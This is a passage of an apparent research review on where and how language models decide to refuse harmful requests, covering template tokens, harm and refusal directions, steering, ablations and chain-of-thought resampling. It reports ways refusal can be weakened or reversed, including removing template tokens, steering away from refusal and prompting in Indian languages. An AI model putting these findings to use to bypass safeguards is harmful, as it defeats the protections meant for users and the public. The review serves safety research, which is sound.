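In a model that doesn't reason first, the template tokens between the request and the reply are the last place where information about harm can collect before the model writes its first word. During fine-tuning, the model also learned to begin its refusals directly after these tokens. Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active on them, and suggest that fine-tuning with the chat template may be the reason. When they left the tokens out, the features' activation fell sharply.

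The models also refused less often without the template tokens, but Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the unfamiliar format, not necessarily to the loss of the refusal features. Removing the tokens also weakened refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, and the same caution applies there. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong and colleagues (2025) argue that models' safety decisions depend too heavily on information gathered in the template.

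Adding template tokens is a cleaner test than removing them. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) had models continue partial harmful replies written by another model, with and without a fresh assistant header, the template tokens that open the model's turn. After 500 tokens of a harmful reply, the chat version of Gemma 2 9B refused to continue in at most 1.3 percent of cases on each of four collections of requests. Inserting the header after the same text raised the refusal rate to between 79 and 94 percent. The header probably recreates the situation in which the model learned to refuse, at the start of a turn with something harmful just before it.

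Zhang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell harmful replies from harmless ones using the model's activations. Classifiers that used the inserted header tokens were more than 99.5 percent accurate, clearly better than those that used the last token of the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, as the reply grew longer, the two kinds of reply became easier to separate at the header but harder to separate at the last token of the reply. The harmful and harmless replies came from different sources, so the classifiers may have learned some differences in style. But those differences were available at both positions, so they can't easily explain why the header worked better.

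To look for the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues followed seven refusal-linked transcoder features through one harmful continuation in Gemma 2. The features were nearly inactive during the continuation and became active again on the inserted header, especially on the word that marks the model's turn and the line break after it. The context already contained plenty of harmful content, so these features seem to depend on a particular position as well as evidence of harm. The experiment used a single prompt and transcoders from the base model. The researchers recorded the features without changing them, so the experiment doesn't establish that they caused the renewed refusal.

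Other template tokens can play a similar role. Some reasoning models can skip their chain of thought, and the template then contains an empty pair of thinking tags. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies attention heads that attend to this empty span when the model receives a harmful request. Interventions on these heads confirmed that they support refusal.

### Harm in the middle layers, refusal at the end

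Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied refusal over the course of generation in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They traced directions and whole blocks, not dictionary features, so their results can show where steps occur in the model but not which concepts are involved. Sarvam-30B has 30 billion parameters and 19 layers, numbered from 0. Every layer but the first replaces the MLP block with a mixture of experts, made up of 128 smaller networks, of which the model uses six for each token, and a shared one that is always active.

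Models that refuse a harmful request in English often answer it in a less widely used language. To find out why, Kompella and Mahajan paired 100 harmful prompts with similar harmless ones in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. For each language, they computed a harm direction from the difference in mean activations between the harmful and harmless prompts.

In layer 11, the English direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 with the Indian-language directions, which had a similarity of 0.95 with one another. A classifier identified the language with 99.6 percent accuracy from layer 1 but only 40 percent from layer 11, where chance is 17 percent. The middle layers therefore represent harm in much the same way in all six languages, so a failure to detect harm is unlikely to explain the uneven refusals. The English signal was stronger, however, with a direction of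 length 37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the others.

Kompella and Mahajan separately computed a refusal direction by comparing refusals with compliant replies at the point where the model gives its verdict. Its cosine similarity with the harm direction was at most 0.10 in absolute value at every layer. The length of the difference between refusing and complying grew from 2.2 in layer 4 to 81.7 in layer 18, the last layer. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle layers and writes the refusal in the late ones, along a different direction.

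The nearly right angle between the two directions is only weak evidence for two separate steps, because the directions come from different tokens and different comparisons. The choice of tokens and comparisons can change the angle a great deal, as the conflicting results for GPT-OSS-20B showed. Activations in Sarvam's last layer are also unusually large in general, so some of the growth in length is probably unrelated to refusal.

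### One pass or every step

Kompella and Mahajan then tested whether the harm direction could cause a refusal within one pass. They added it to the activations at layer 10 and used the logit lens to estimate the probability of a refusal word at later layers. The logit lens converts an intermediate vector into word scores as if the vector came from the last layer.

| Layer | Change in the log probability of a refusal word |
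|---|---|
| 10 | +1.70 |
| 12 | +1.62 |
| 14 | +0.62 |
| 18 (output) | −1.31 |

The increase had disappeared by the output. When they instead added the direction at every step of generation, the model refused 65 percent of the harmful prompts in Indian languages that it had answered before (95 percent interval 50 to 78). It refused only 4 percent of the harmless prompts. Adding a random direction of the same length led to refusals on about 13 percent of the harmful prompts, so the choice of direction mattered. Adding the refusal direction itself led to at most one refusal in five attempts.

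They infer that the model builds up its refusal as it writes rather than deriving it from the harm signal in one pass. But the two tests are hard to compare, because the first measured one word and the second measured complete replies. Even without the intervention, the refusal word had a log probability of about −38 at the output, so it was practically impossible as the next word. The harm direction could have changed which of the plausible words came next, and that could have changed the verdict, without making the refusal word any more likely.

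Researchers could better separate the two explanations by adding the harm direction only while the model writes its first few tokens. If the model still refused as often, those tokens would be enough to keep the refusal going. If refusals dropped once the direction was removed, the model would have to keep using the harm signal throughout.

The direction also had to enter at an early layer within each pass. Refusal rates were 80 to 93 percent when Kompella and Mahajan added it at layers 5, 8 or 10, but 47 percent at layer 12 and 29 percent at layer 14. They infer that whether the model refuses or complies is settled around layers 11 and 12. Adding the direction at layer 10 with the same strength produced 80 percent refusal in this comparison and 65 percent in the main experiment, so small differences between layers mean little.

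### A writer and an opposer

Kompella and Mahajan used two methods to estimate how much each block contributes to the score of a refusal word. One measures what the block adds directly to the score, and the other is activation times gradient. By both methods, the expert block in the last layer promoted refusal and the attention block in the same layer opposed it. With the gradient method, the expert block contributed +9.5 and the attention block −8.9, while the contributions of all other layers were near zero. Because the two nearly cancel, a fairly small change to either could alter the outcome.

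They tested this on harmful prompts that the model had answered. They also measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

| Change in the last layer | Harmful prompts newly refused | Perplexity relative to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output halved | 54% | 1.09 |
| Attention output cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Expert output doubled | 50% | 2.16 |
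| Shared expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 |
| Selected attention heads edited | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 |

Halving the attention output was the best option, and it made the model refuse only one of 35 harmless prompts. The result for doubling the expert output comes from six prompts, and the resulting text was too degraded to count as clean refusals. Editing individual heads did no better than leaving the model alone, but this test was weak because generation stopped before most outputs showed whether the model would refuse.

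The late layers may also explain the gap between languages. For each layer, Kompella and Mahajan listed the ten experts whose use was most strongly related to harm. The overlap (Jaccard similarity) between the lists for English and the Indian languages fell from 0.43 in layer 11 to 0.03 in layer 18, which is about chance level. The shared harm signal seems to reach different experts in different languages, so refusal could fail in one language while it works in another.

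Part of the analysis was repeated on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an unrelated mixture-of-experts model. This model complied with 28 percent of harmful prompts in Indian languages and 7 percent of those in English. A late expert block again promoted refusal, and an attention block opposed it just as strongly. Strengthening the expert blocks raised the refusal rate by at most 24 percentage points, to 59 percent, and larger changes made the text incoherent.

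The Qwen3-30B-A3B result supports the account of a writer and an opposer but can't support the one about timing, because that model doesn't reason before it answers. The claims about generation rest on results from Sarvam-30B alone, with small samples and an automatic judge.

### Where the signal falls in a chain of thought

Attention heads also suppress refusal in other reasoning models. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at every token of the chain of thought. In poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose during the reasoning, levelled off, and then dropped abruptly at the template tokens that close the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. A small number of attention heads suppressed refusal at these tokens, and ablating about 3 percent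 of heads reduced harmful answers to below 10 percent.

The examples of refusal came from harmful requests and the other examples from ordinary chat, so the classifier may detect harm as much as refusal. The high values during the reasoning could mean only that the model recognises the request as harmful. The ablation is stronger evidence because it changed the replies.

Yang, Yu and colleagues found a drop at the opposite end, on the first token of the reasoning. They measured the projection onto refusal directions taken from ordinary chat models of the same families and compared each reasoning model with its chat counterpart. In all three pairs, the gap widened at the first token, by 20, 100 and 189 percent of the projections' average size.

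Yin and colleagues studied the same three reasoning models, among others, yet one measure falls at the start of the reasoning and the other only at the end. The two measures evidently track different signals, which is a good reason not to rely on either alone to determine when refusal is settled.

Yang, Yu and colleagues also intervened at the first token. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word reduced harmful answers from 49 to 20 percent in one model and from 37 to 4 percent in another. A specially trained token at the same position reduced them to 5 and 2 percent, though with more needless refusals. A token trained in the same way for the start of the prompt didn't reduce them. These results show that intervening at the first position of the reasoning can be very effective, but not that refusal is normally settled there, because an opening word influences everything that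 follows.

### Generating the reasoning again

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) used repeated sampling, which doesn't require choosing a direction. For each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, four reasoning models generated five chains of thought, then five replies from each chain. If refusal were settled before the reasoning began, replies from different chains would vary no more than replies from the same chain. In all four models, fixing the chain made whether the model refused vary much less, so the written reasoning influences refusal.

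For each of two models, Yamaguchi and colleagues then selected 32 prompts on which the outcome depended almost entirely on the chain of thought. They cut the chains after each sentence and let the model continue ten times from there. In the version of Llama 3.1 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences usually settled the outcome, and often the first sentence alone did. One opening that presented the question as someone else's request led to refusal in all 15 continuations, while another with nearly the same meaning almost always led to compliance. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model also distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was settled more gradually.

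They suspect that distillation teaches a model to imitate the form of deliberation without its full function. GPT-OSS-20B learned to reason about safety policies through reinforcement learning, but it is also larger, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training. The selected prompts are also unusual, since many others led to the same outcome whatever the model wrote.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, separated the influence of the written reasoning from that of the activations. They steered the same distilled Llama model away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering reversed about 40 percent of the refusals when the model kept its original reasoning and 70 percent when it had no reasoning, so the original text had helped to maintain the refusal. Steering reversed 94 percent when the model rewrote its reasoning under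 steering. With steering turned off, the rewritten reasoning still reversed 48 percent.

The refusal therefore depends on both the text and the activations. These results come from a single model, at the layers where steering worked best, so they are better evidence that both matter than of how much each contributes.

### An early decision or a gradual one?

For a plain request to a model that doesn't reason first, the evidence suggests that refusal is settled early. Refusal features peak on the template tokens, and the refusal usually begins with the first word. But Kazei's experiments with forced openings showed that a reply that starts like a refusal doesn't always become one. The experiments with inserted headers suggest that chat models are poor at reconsidering whether to refuse once a harmful reply is under way, although their activations still carry the information needed to do so.

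In reasoning models, the text the model writes is one of the causes of refusal, so tracing features only up to the first token leaves out part of the explanation. How early the outcome becomes fixed seems to depend on the model and the prompt. The Sarvam result is compatible with a gradual decision, but also with an early one, where the harm direction tips the outcome in the first few words and the text then maintains it.

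To trace the refusal better, researchers could first generate the reasoning several times to find the sentence after which the outcome rarely changes. They could then build attribution graphs for the tokens in that sentence and for the tokens that end the reasoning. The studies of reasoning models described here used directions, classifiers, attention heads or the text itself, so they don't show which dictionary features carry the refusal from one sentence to the next.
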